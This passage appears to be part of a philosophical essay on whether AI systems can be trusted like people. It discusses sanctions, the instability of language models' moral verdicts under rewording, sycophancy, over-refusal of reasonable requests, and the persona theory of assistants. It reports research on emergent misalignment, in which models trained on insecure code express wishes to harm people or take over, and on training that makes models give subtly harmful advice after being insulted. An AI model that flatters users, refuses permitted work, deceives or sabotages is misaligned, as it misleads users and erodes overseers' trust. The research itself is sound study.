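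This view makes shared experience important again, but the developers and the community are the ones who need it. It suits a clinic whose patients can meet the people responsible for its diagnostic software. It is less clear how it would work for a chatbot with users around the world, most of whom will never meet anyone from the company that develops it.

Trustworthy people can also build a system that behaves badly. Engineers may sincerely care about Leila and still not know what answers their chatbot will give about her tablets. One response to Simion and Kelp, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), therefore requires both that the technology is reliable and that the other agents involved are trustworthy. An honest company can at least admit that its chatbot is erratic. If the company is dishonest, Leila has no assurance that the next version will be as good, even if the current one is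 accurate.

### Sanctions and having something to lose

People often trust strangers whose goodwill they have had no chance to judge. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this trust rests on a community that notices and punishes misconduct, which restores the norm. In its account, guilt, shame and the fear of exclusion drive this process, mostly without anyone planning it. The essay, which presents its argument as a hypothesis, concludes that an AI doesn't currently deserve this kind of trust because it feels none of these emotions and has nothing to lose.

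The essay cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people paid to punish free riders even though they gained nothing from it. Cooperation held up when people could punish free riders but collapsed when they couldn't. The essay also cites research finding that a single betrayal can outweigh a long record of honesty, whereas a single failure does much less damage to a reputation for ability. These findings support the claim that communities enforce norms, but punishment doesn't always help. In the public goods games from southern Europe, free riders punished generous players too, and cooperation suffered.

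Sanctions can deter wrongdoing beforehand or correct it afterwards. Deterrence works only on someone who minds what will happen to them, and on the essay's account an AI doesn't mind anything. Correction can work anyway, because engineers can withdraw or retrain a system whatever it feels, and one successful correction can reach every copy. But every copy has the fault until engineers find it, so correction doesn't protect the first people harmed.

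The essay accepts that humans already correct AI in this way, but objects that the correction comes from outside the AI. But by its own account, much of what keeps people honest also comes from outside them. The essay is also in tension with Baier, because if fear of punishment is what makes strangers safe to deal with, she would say that people merely rely on them, as they do on the employer who fears the law.

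People depend on courts, companies and aircraft without having grown up with them, so all three help test whether trust requires shared social experience. Customers pay companies in advance for goods they haven't seen. A company has no childhood and can't feel ashamed, but it can lose money, customers and lawsuits. A litigant may share neither a language nor a religion with the judge, but she can read the judge's reasons and appeal. Neither the customer nor the litigant needs a common upbringing, in the narrow sense, with the institution they depend on.

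The essay replies that people still make the decisions in companies and courts. When the written rules don't cover a case, a judge or manager can feel that something is wrong, and that feeling affects the result. This reply is good but limited. These institutions show that rules and penalties can make strangers dependable, but the evidence comes only from humans.

An aircraft feels nothing and has nothing to lose, but the essay itself accepts that people trust objects such as bridges and calculators. Passengers depend on engineers to test the parts, mechanics to inspect them and investigators to find out why earlier planes crashed. Correction works well here because the people responsible for the aircraft do have something to lose. But engineers decide in advance what each part should do, whereas a language model working as an agent may have to choose between actions that nobody listed beforehand.

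None of the three is therefore a close precedent for such an agent. Courts have wide discretion, but human judges exercise it, and aircraft parts have hardly any. Institutions can most easily support reliance on AI where they limit its discretion, as Waymo does with a separate layer that blocks unsafe paths, or where someone checks its choices before they take effect. They can also penalise the company, and Ryan notes that makers of self-driving cars were already accepting responsibility for crashes. The threat of punishment then falls on a company that cares about it, but it improves the car's behaviour only if the company understands the car well enough to fix it.

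### The role of shared experience

The essay on sanctions comes closest to treating shared experience as necessary. It argues that the feelings behind human norms developed because people depended on one another to survive, and that training can't copy them. But it suggests that an AI might develop something similar without a human childhood if its own survival came to depend on people, though it warns that an AI with a drive to survive and no such dependence would have a motive to deceive them. Amugongo and colleagues also treat a shared history as essential to trust, but that history doesn't have to include the software.

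Shared experience is useful evidence of goodwill. Baier's condition is that the other person cares, and Leila can reasonably expect this of a pharmacist who grew up among people who fell ill and looked after each other. Showing that only someone with a human past can care about others would take a further argument, and the example of dogs makes that claim doubtful. Some philosophers add that trust requires shared values, but two people can come to hold the same values in different ways. Hardin's condition is that the pharmacist wants her relationship with Leila to continue and, for that reason, treats Leila's interests as part of her own. Knowing how people live helps Leila guess what the pharmacist wants from the relationship, but it isn't part of the condition.

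Normative expectations depend a little more on shared experience. A trustee has to understand what others are counting on, including things they haven't said, and most people learn this by growing up among others. The babysitter with the purple paint missed a limit that nobody had thought to tell him about. An AI would have to learn such limits from written records and correction. It might learn them badly, but that is a question about how well it learns. Bailey's second premise belongs to this family of accounts, so it doesn't by itself exclude an agent that acquired its norms in an unusual way.

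Shared experience is irrelevant to whether someone has met an explicit commitment. A foreign supplier who promises delivery by Tuesday has kept the promise if the goods arrive by then, whatever his upbringing. Local custom matters more with unspoken commitments, because an outsider may not realise he has taken one on. Simion and Kelp's account does not require shared experience. Under this account, the cancer-detection system meets its obligation by finding the tumours.

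## Moral reasoning as a source of predictable conduct

Suppose a pharmacist realises in the afternoon that she gave Leila the wrong tablets that morning. She could ring Leila at once, say nothing, or alter the records to make a colleague look responsible. Most people would expect her to ring, because shared norms rule out most of what she could do. In the fourth premise, Bailey attributes this predictability to moral reasoning, which people keep adjusting to ethical standards and to what others think of them.

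### Intuition and reasoning in people

In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and only then look for reasons, as a lawyer looks for arguments that favour a client. On this view, the pharmacist immediately feels she has to ring, and works out why only if someone asks.

Moral intuitions can depend on details whose moral importance is hard to explain. In a pair of dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. *A moral Turing test* notes that people are less willing to do this by pushing a man onto the tracks than by diverting the trolley towards him. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* adds that people can reach contradictory judgements about the same issue because of irrelevant differences in how it is described.

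This doesn't necessarily make people hard to predict. An observer who knows about the trolley effect will predict people's verdicts better than one who assumes they only count lives. A widely shared intuition is as good a basis for prediction as a widely shared argument. But it does suggest that Bailey is wrong to credit moral reasoning for people's predictability. People may be predictable mainly because they react alike, while their reasoning matters more afterwards, when others hold them to the reasons they gave.

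Careful reasoning can make people harder to predict. Medical ethicists reason about difficult cases for a living, but *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that they disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks. Knowing that an ethicist will think hard about a patient's refusal of treatment doesn't tell you what the ethicist will recommend.

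Bailey's claim that people adjust to how others see them has better evidence. *The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) describes research by Slepian and Ames in which strangers' judgements of people's faces predicted who would behave in a trustworthy way in a game involving deception. The link depended on the players' expectations, as those who expected others to trust them tended to behave that way. But someone who expects suspicion whatever he does has less reason to behave well. People can also adjust to how others see them without any moral reasoning.

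### Moral performance and moral competence

A chatbot can give morally acceptable advice without anyone knowing why it gave that advice. In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving such answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

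The roadmap describes tests of competence as critical for predicting what models will do. Suppose a chatbot advises a man not to lie to his wife. If its advice depends on the harm the lie would do, an observer can predict that it will let him lie about where he is going while he plans her surprise party. If it has only learned that advice columns usually condemn lying to one's wife, the observer can't predict what it will say about the party.

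The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026) that this is difficult to test because language models have learned from the standard moral dilemmas and people's commentary on them. Testers therefore need unfamiliar cases. Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a father who donates sperm to help his son conceive a child. This looks a little like incest but has different ethical implications, and a model that condemned it as incest would be responding to the resemblance.

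Testers also need to change one detail at a time to see whether a system's judgment changes only when the detail is morally relevant. Keeping a surprise party secret can make a lie more acceptable, but the day of the week makes no difference. Because norms differ between cultures, testers can't grade every answer against a single answer key. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

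In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that current models probably reason about moral problems better than the median human. His group generated 1,000 short written cases and asked models to pick out the morally relevant features. When the researchers added irrelevant material, such as an unrelated chat transcript, the models still picked out much the same features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found, in a test with only twelve cases, that such material made models do worse relative to people.

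Lazar admits that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters. He also distinguishes recognising reasons from acting on them. Someone can give excellent moral advice and not follow it, so a model's skill in analysing written cases is only indirect evidence of how it will act.

### Ratings of AI moral advice

Several studies have asked people to compare AI advice with an expert's. In one, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance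 didn't differ significantly.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4, using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. Their 187 participants included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. When participants saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%. The preferences among the experts and the students could be due to chance.

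In a second experiment, with 642 people, the researchers asked one group in advance whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, and they chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time, while a third group read them without labels and chose his 46.3% of the time. Much of the initial reluctance therefore seems to have come from not having seen what the AI would write.

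Good prose may account for some of these ratings. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to make its style more like his. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explained the model's advantage over undergraduates in an earlier experiment.

These ratings also measure performance. Participants read an answer to one version of a dilemma, so they couldn't tell whether the model would have given the opposite advice if the letter had been worded differently, which someone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know.

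### Answers that change with the wording

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

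The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. People didn't show this bias. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 474 new participants and in a third based on everyday conflicts from Reddit.

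The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the version with only pre-training and one adapted using data from psychology experiments did not. Post-training as a chatbot therefore seems to have introduced the biases or made them much stronger. The biases can't simply result from lacking a human upbringing, because the unbiased versions lacked one too.

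Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models for verdicts on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the range of 4% to 13% of verdicts that changed when the models judged the same unaltered post again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as in the third person, changed 24.3%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, instead of afterwards, changed 22.8%.

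In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the models blamed him.

A user could partly anticipate this instability by asking the same question several times and being wary if the answers differed. Verdicts that varied when the researchers repeated a question were also more likely to change when they reworded it. Verdicts that blamed the other person in the quarrel changed 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not clearly steadier.

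These models are now old, but newer ones can be just as sensitive when they act as agents. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent detects a leak at a chemical plant and must decide whether to intervene, although its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, it decides whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to explain a financial company's data policy or just send a link.

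Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness. They worded each level in five ways, keeping every morally relevant fact the same, and ran each combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, the largest shift of any model. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

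How much this harms prediction depends on what the observer knows. If a model always intervenes with three of the wordings and never with the other two, someone who has the exact wording and a record of earlier runs can predict every decision. Someone who knows only the facts of the leak can do no better than forecast 60% each time. That gives a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Shared norms usually help this second kind of observer. For example, people can predict that the pharmacist will ring Leila without knowing how the pharmacist worded the problem to herself.

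As the situation became more serious, the models' choices mostly shifted in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. So an observer could often predict how a change in the facts would affect a model's decision, even if she couldn't predict the decision itself.

Libert and colleagues tested only three scripted scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and had no human comparison group. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a different result from experiments with choices such as whether to protect an unframed watercolour or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat from the rain. Rewording 262 of these prompts did not reliably change how often four models put the living creature first. The results may differ because these choices were easier or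 the rewordings milder. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, so wording may matter most where the considerations on each side are nearly balanced.

A model can also answer one dilemma consistently and vary its answers to another. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. It said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. When they asked whether to push a man in front of the trolley, it said no 89% of the time and never said yes. Another model, o1-mini, recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

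### Sycophancy

Some models can tell a test from real use, which counts against Bailey's claim that AI doesn't adjust to how others perceive it. Human approval also affects models more directly. Developers commonly ask people which of several answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. A user's complaints can also change a model's replies later in the same conversation.

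The models may adjust too much. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. One way to test for it is to describe the same quarrel from each side. A sycophantic model sides with whoever tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of such cases.

Making a model more consistent in other ways may not cure moral sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in training a model to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its rate of moral sycophancy hardly changed, going from 45.3% to 44%.

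The models' responses also depend on how people ask for advice. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict, the models put the blame solely on the person who wrote the post 38.2% of the time. When they gave the models only the post, this fell to 9.2%, and the replies tended towards support and practical suggestions. People usually bring their problems to a chatbot in a way more like this. But the man who insisted he had done nothing wrong got more blame, so the models were not just agreeing with whatever the user wrote.

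Bailey could reply that this is the wrong kind of adjustment. The driver in his example has to answer to people with very different views of the crash. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, and the other person isn't there to object. It can therefore please the user instead of meeting a standard that everyone involved could accept.

Sycophancy makes a model predictable in one respect, because an observer who knows what a user wants to hear can guess roughly what the model will say. But the user learns very little from the answer. If Leila asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model says yes because she seems to hope so, its answer gives her no evidence that they are safe.

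### Written norms and the case for judgement

AI companies also try to set norms for their models in writing. Anthropic's constitution generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its models, which it had not yet used in training. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

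These documents serve some of the purposes of an upbringing, though children mostly learn honesty by watching honest adults and copying them, as the philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu points out in an interview for *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (Niccum, 2025). She thinks AI systems can imitate good conduct in the same way without being moral agents. One advantage of a published code over an upbringing is that strangers can read it. Leila can't look up how her pharmacist was raised, but she can read what a company intends its chatbot to do, which helps her predict the chatbot only if the training worked.

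An AI system is easier to predict when it follows fixed rules than when it uses judgement. If a chatbot must never name a dose, a patient who has mislaid the label for her prescribed drug knows it won't tell her how much to take. A chatbot with discretion might help her, but she would find it harder to predict whether it will. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges this advantage of rules and adds that they make violations easier to spot. Anthropic still prefers judgement for most purposes, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and training a model on a narrow rule might affect its character more widely.

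Brophy (2025) makes a similar case in *Black Box Deployed*. Older programs that reasoned about ethics from explicit rules were predictable within their scope but handled unusual cases badly. He argues that people should expect only "broad predictability" from language models, meaning that their actions consistently fit widely accepted moral principles even when nobody can say exactly what they will do. In the same way, a chess spectator can know that the engine will win without knowing how. Lazar adds that AI agents will face too many kinds of situation for anyone to write a rule for each.

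Lazar and two colleagues tested how models respond when a user wants help getting round a rule that is unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok often helped with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better but still refused too many reasonable requests. Lazar blames the GPT models' refusals on the Model Spec. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how closely the models follow that document.

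The GPT models were the easiest to predict in this test because they usually refused. To predict what Claude will do, an observer first has to decide whether the rule is unjust, and then hope that Claude judges it the same way. That is close to simulating another person's decision. Giving an AI more discretion therefore makes it more important that its values resemble the observer's. A fixed rule largely avoids this problem, since people can foresee its effects even if they think the rule is stupid.

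A preference for judgement doesn't guarantee flexible behaviour. In Libert and colleagues' finance scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always explained the data policy itself. It did so even after the legal team had warned that its internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for sending a link 85–90% of the time. Although the two models did opposite things, an observer could have learned to predict either one in the ordinary version of the scenario.

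Written norms may also predict conduct better in some situations than in others. Lazar and other colleagues created 100 sets of seven outcomes, each clearly better than the last, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose the better outcomes in a set more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model with only pre-training scored 10%. The best models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the character this training produces is weaker on more distant subjects, but he has not yet tested this. If he is right, a company's code will be least useful for predicting conduct in the unforeseen cases that the company leaves to the model's judgement.

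### Judging whether people are trustworthy

D'Cruz and colleagues ask whether people should trust AI systems to judge how trustworthy other people are, for example when a lender uses one to decide whether to grant a loan.

The main example comes from a newspaper advice column. A woman identified as GH had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was living with an abusive partner and had no money of her own. She paid off the debt after leaving him, but her low credit score still prevented her from buying a home. The columnist understood that GH had an excuse, but the scoring system recorded only the missed payments.

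With more data, a system might learn how reliably people repay loans after escaping abuse, but D'Cruz and colleagues argue that this would only improve its forecasts. If residents of Tottenham repaid loans less often when their football team was losing, that fact could also improve a forecast, but nobody would accept it as an excuse. D'Cruz and colleagues think people recognise real excuses through empathy, by imagining themselves in the other person's position, and that AI systems can't do this.

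A track record can make someone seem less or more trustworthy than they are. If a friend fails to collect you from the airport because his partner had to go to hospital, that doesn't show he is untrustworthy. If he turns up only because a radio programme about airports reminded him, he deserves less trust than his punctuality suggests.

D'Cruz and colleagues concede that empathy has serious faults, including that people feel it more readily for members of their own group. A simple model that uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates predicts who will fail to appear better than almost all human bail judges. D'Cruz and colleagues still want an empathic person to take part in decisions about someone's trustworthiness, even if this makes the forecasts less accurate.

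The best reply is that the columnist learned about the abuse because GH told her. This fits Eyal and colleagues' finding that talking to people helps more than imagining their point of view. A language model can also read GH's letter, and Lazar reports that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying what matters morally in written cases. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people rated ChatGPT's answers to readers' problems as more empathetic than the columnists'.

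Ratings like these don't resolve D'Cruz and colleagues' concern that the appearance of empathy could lead people to trust a system too much. But if a system can reliably distinguish between someone who missed payments because of an abusive partner and someone who missed them because of a losing football team, it can do at least part of what they thought required empathy, whether or not it feels anything. Their 2022 argument now looks too pessimistic about what AI can recognise.

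The objection is still a good one against systems built only to forecast. A credit-scoring program trained for accuracy will account for abuse only if that improves its predictions, even if a language model could explain why abuse is an excuse. The lender would have to decide that excuses matter and design the process to include them.

Using a language model to read GH's letter would bring back the problem of sycophancy. If the model would side with the bank just as readily after reading the bank's account, its acceptance of GH's excuse is weak evidence that the excuse is valid. The lender would need to give the model both accounts and check that it reached the same verdict whichever one it read first.

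## What language models take from human life, and what they lack

A language model can recognise GH's excuse for her missed payments, though it has never owed money, because its training text includes a lot of writing by people who have. This knowledge might also make the model easier to predict, if it behaves like the people it has learned about. But a model may know how people behave without behaving that way itself, just as someone who has read hundreds of books about sailors may know what a good captain would do in a storm and still act very differently at sea.

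The persona selection model is the most developed argument that language models do behave like people in their training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set it out in February 2026, though they say others had the main idea earlier. According to this theory, the network learns to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, in pre-training, and post-training draws out one of them. If the theory is right, people can predict an AI assistant's behavior by asking what sort of person would do what it has done, much as Sam predicts Nora.

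### The assistant as a character

In one of the Anthropic researchers' examples, a network with only pre-training continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this convincingly, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

The assistant is one more character of this kind, so the researchers distinguish it from the network, as readers distinguish the characters in a novel from its author. They think attributing beliefs and goals to the network may be a mistake, but they see no problem with attributing them to the character.

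When developers train a model to give a certain reply to a certain request, the assistant also becomes more like the sort of character who would reply that way in other respects. An observer can therefore predict the training's wider effects by asking what sort of character would give that reply.

### Insecure code

The best-known evidence for this rule comes from experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, even in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The persona selection model explains it by what the code suggests about its author. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs may well be malicious, and malicious people do other harmful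 things.

A made-up example shows how quickly such an inference can work. Suppose the network starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is a conscientious programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and a 2% probability that it is a malicious one, who does so 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a probability of malice of about 51% (0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01)). After a second, the probability is about 98%.

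Now suppose the user asks for insecure code. Both kinds of programmer might then write it 90% of the time, so the answer gives no evidence about which kind the assistant is, and the probability of malice stays at 2%. Real models behave roughly like this. When experimenters used the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it explicitly, the models did not become broadly misaligned. The Anthropic researchers compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. They don't claim that training follows Bayes' rule exactly, and they think the strictest version of the comparison goes beyond the evidence.

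Other experiments show the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but not on any examples of Pangolin doing so. When experimenters later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

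The bird names are impressive evidence, because it is hard to see what connects them to the number of states except the kind of person who would get both wrong today. But these results surprised researchers, and it is easier to explain a result afterwards than to predict it. The Anthropic researchers do make some predictions, though they don't report testing this one: if a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it doesn't know of any should make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't discuss them should not.

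### Shared internal features

If the assistant is one of the characters from pre-training, the network should represent it in much the same way as the others. Interpretability researchers explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. One team studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a feature that was more active in them than usual. The models misbehaved more when the team strengthened this feature and less when they suppressed it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so the narrow training seems to have moved the assistant towards a type of character that the network already represented.

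Emotions provide a similar test. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, someone sits at a table set for two, across from a photograph and a small urn. A simple classifier could tell these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly using only the internal activity of six fairly small models. This worked even for models that had only been pre-trained, as the persona selection model predicts, but most other theories in which models learn about people from text would predict this too.

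The evidence from features may also be one-sided, because features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later. Researchers would then tend to find the human-like parts first. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and many of these related to behaviour such as refusing requests. The Anthropic researchers say they can't yet tell how much these features matter.

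### Influences besides the persona

Even someone who understood the assistant's character perfectly couldn't predict everything it does. Language models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake a careful, well-informed person wouldn't make. The Anthropic researchers attribute such mistakes to the limits of the network, which produces the assistant much as an author writes a character. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will give that belief even to a chemist she means to be brilliant. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that an observer also has to know the network's weaknesses. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can blame almost any inhuman behaviour on the network's failure to portray the character well.

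The researchers leave open whether anything besides the persona pursues goals. At one extreme, the network is like an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character but has no aims. There are also possibilities in between. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or, whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The second character would not be lying, but the answer would still mislead the user.

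In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across many versions of the test. Before post-training, the model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

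The word was missing from the user's lines, so one of the assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own lines. The assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences itself. The Anthropic researchers don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

Networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so a network doesn't need a persona to pursue a goal. Language models might acquire more goals this way as post-training grows. The researchers write that the persona selection model did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is their impression and not a measurement.

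*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises a related objection to theories on which a language model only plays a role. A role normally requires a player with separate beliefs and aims, so calling the assistant a role leaves it unclear what is playing it. The operating-system view avoids the objection by denying that there is a player, but if there is no player, comparisons with actors and authors explain less than they seem to.

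### Traits from stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a more direct challenge. It studies language models further trained on short stories about people. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to write 6,000 stories, none involving an AI, in which one person asks another for advice on something ordinary, such as planning a trip. In 100 of these stories, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The other 5,900 contain no insults and only good advice.

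The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary chatbot, with another AI playing the user, in situations that did not appear in the stories. When the user stayed polite, the chatbot never gave harmful advice. When the user insulted it partway through, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. The rate was 0.9% for a version trained only on harmless stories and 0.3% for GPT-4.1 without extra training.

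Few people who had read a hundred stories about sabotaging rude customers, mixed in with thousands of other stories, would start doing it themselves. An observer who had seen this chatbot only in polite conversations would have had no warning that it might. The medical AI's good record likewise did not show what it would do under new conditions.

Models also picked up preferences that nobody in the stories states. In one set of 4,000 stories, advisers give good help with spreadsheets, but their body language suggests that they dislike the work. After training on these stories, the language model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over a request for emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which do not appear in the stories.

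Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the two subjects, in case one was easier to learn. On average, the assistant copied the helpful characters in about 50% of tests and the dismissive ones in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, the assistant copied characters with objects from elite universities, such as a branded cup, 49.6% of the time and characters from less prestigious universities 21.7% of the time, although the stories were otherwise alike.

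These results support part of the persona selection model, since the network evidently treats the assistant as similar to some human characters and different from others. But the stories don't show the assistant doing anything, so they give no direct evidence about what sort of character it is. Talking about bees after hearing the word "don't" also isn't a trait of any familiar kind of person. The researchers suggest that the network's internal state just after the trigger is similar in a story and in a chat, so it continues both in a similar way. An observer couldn't predict such a quirk by thinking about the assistant's character, and would need to know what was in the training data.

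The danger may be smaller in real products, where developers mix stories with a lot of other text. *Story Imprinting* reports that some simple quirks survived when the researchers added ordinary chat data. But in a model that had only been pre-trained, the effect became much weaker when they added text similar to pre-training data.

### Choosing what to learn

A model trained on human writing may still choose a different goal from a human when nobody gives it one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. After some practice, players had 144 turns to use as they liked, followed by a surprise test. They earned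 nothing extra for learning the recipes.

People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. They got about 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% right when the test covered the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse in the test, apparently because they had kept making potions they already knew. Unlike people, several models also tended to choose the first potion on the list.

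The researchers described each player by measures such as how often they repeated a goal and how many recipes they remembered. They then calculated the distance from each person to the most similar other person, and from each run of a model to the most similar person. All five models were significantly further from their nearest human than people were from theirs, so the models weren't just behaving like unusual participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people than the other models on several measures, but it didn't match them overall either.

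Asking models to reason first, or to act as human participants, made little difference. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, chose goals differently from them. The five models are now old, but the conclusions held when Molinaro and colleagues had the newer GPT-5.4 play the original online version of the game.

This study shows that the models did not choose goals as people do, but not that they are harder to predict. Different runs of the same model varied very little. Someone who had watched GPT-5 play once could probably have predicted its next game better than a stranger's. They would have gone wrong only if they had assumed GPT-5 would choose the potion they would choose themselves.

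### Participation in a form of life

Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that a language model will still lack something human speakers have, however human its behaviour becomes. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities. Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. If nobody else could check his use of the sign, there would be no difference between using it correctly and only thinking that he had.

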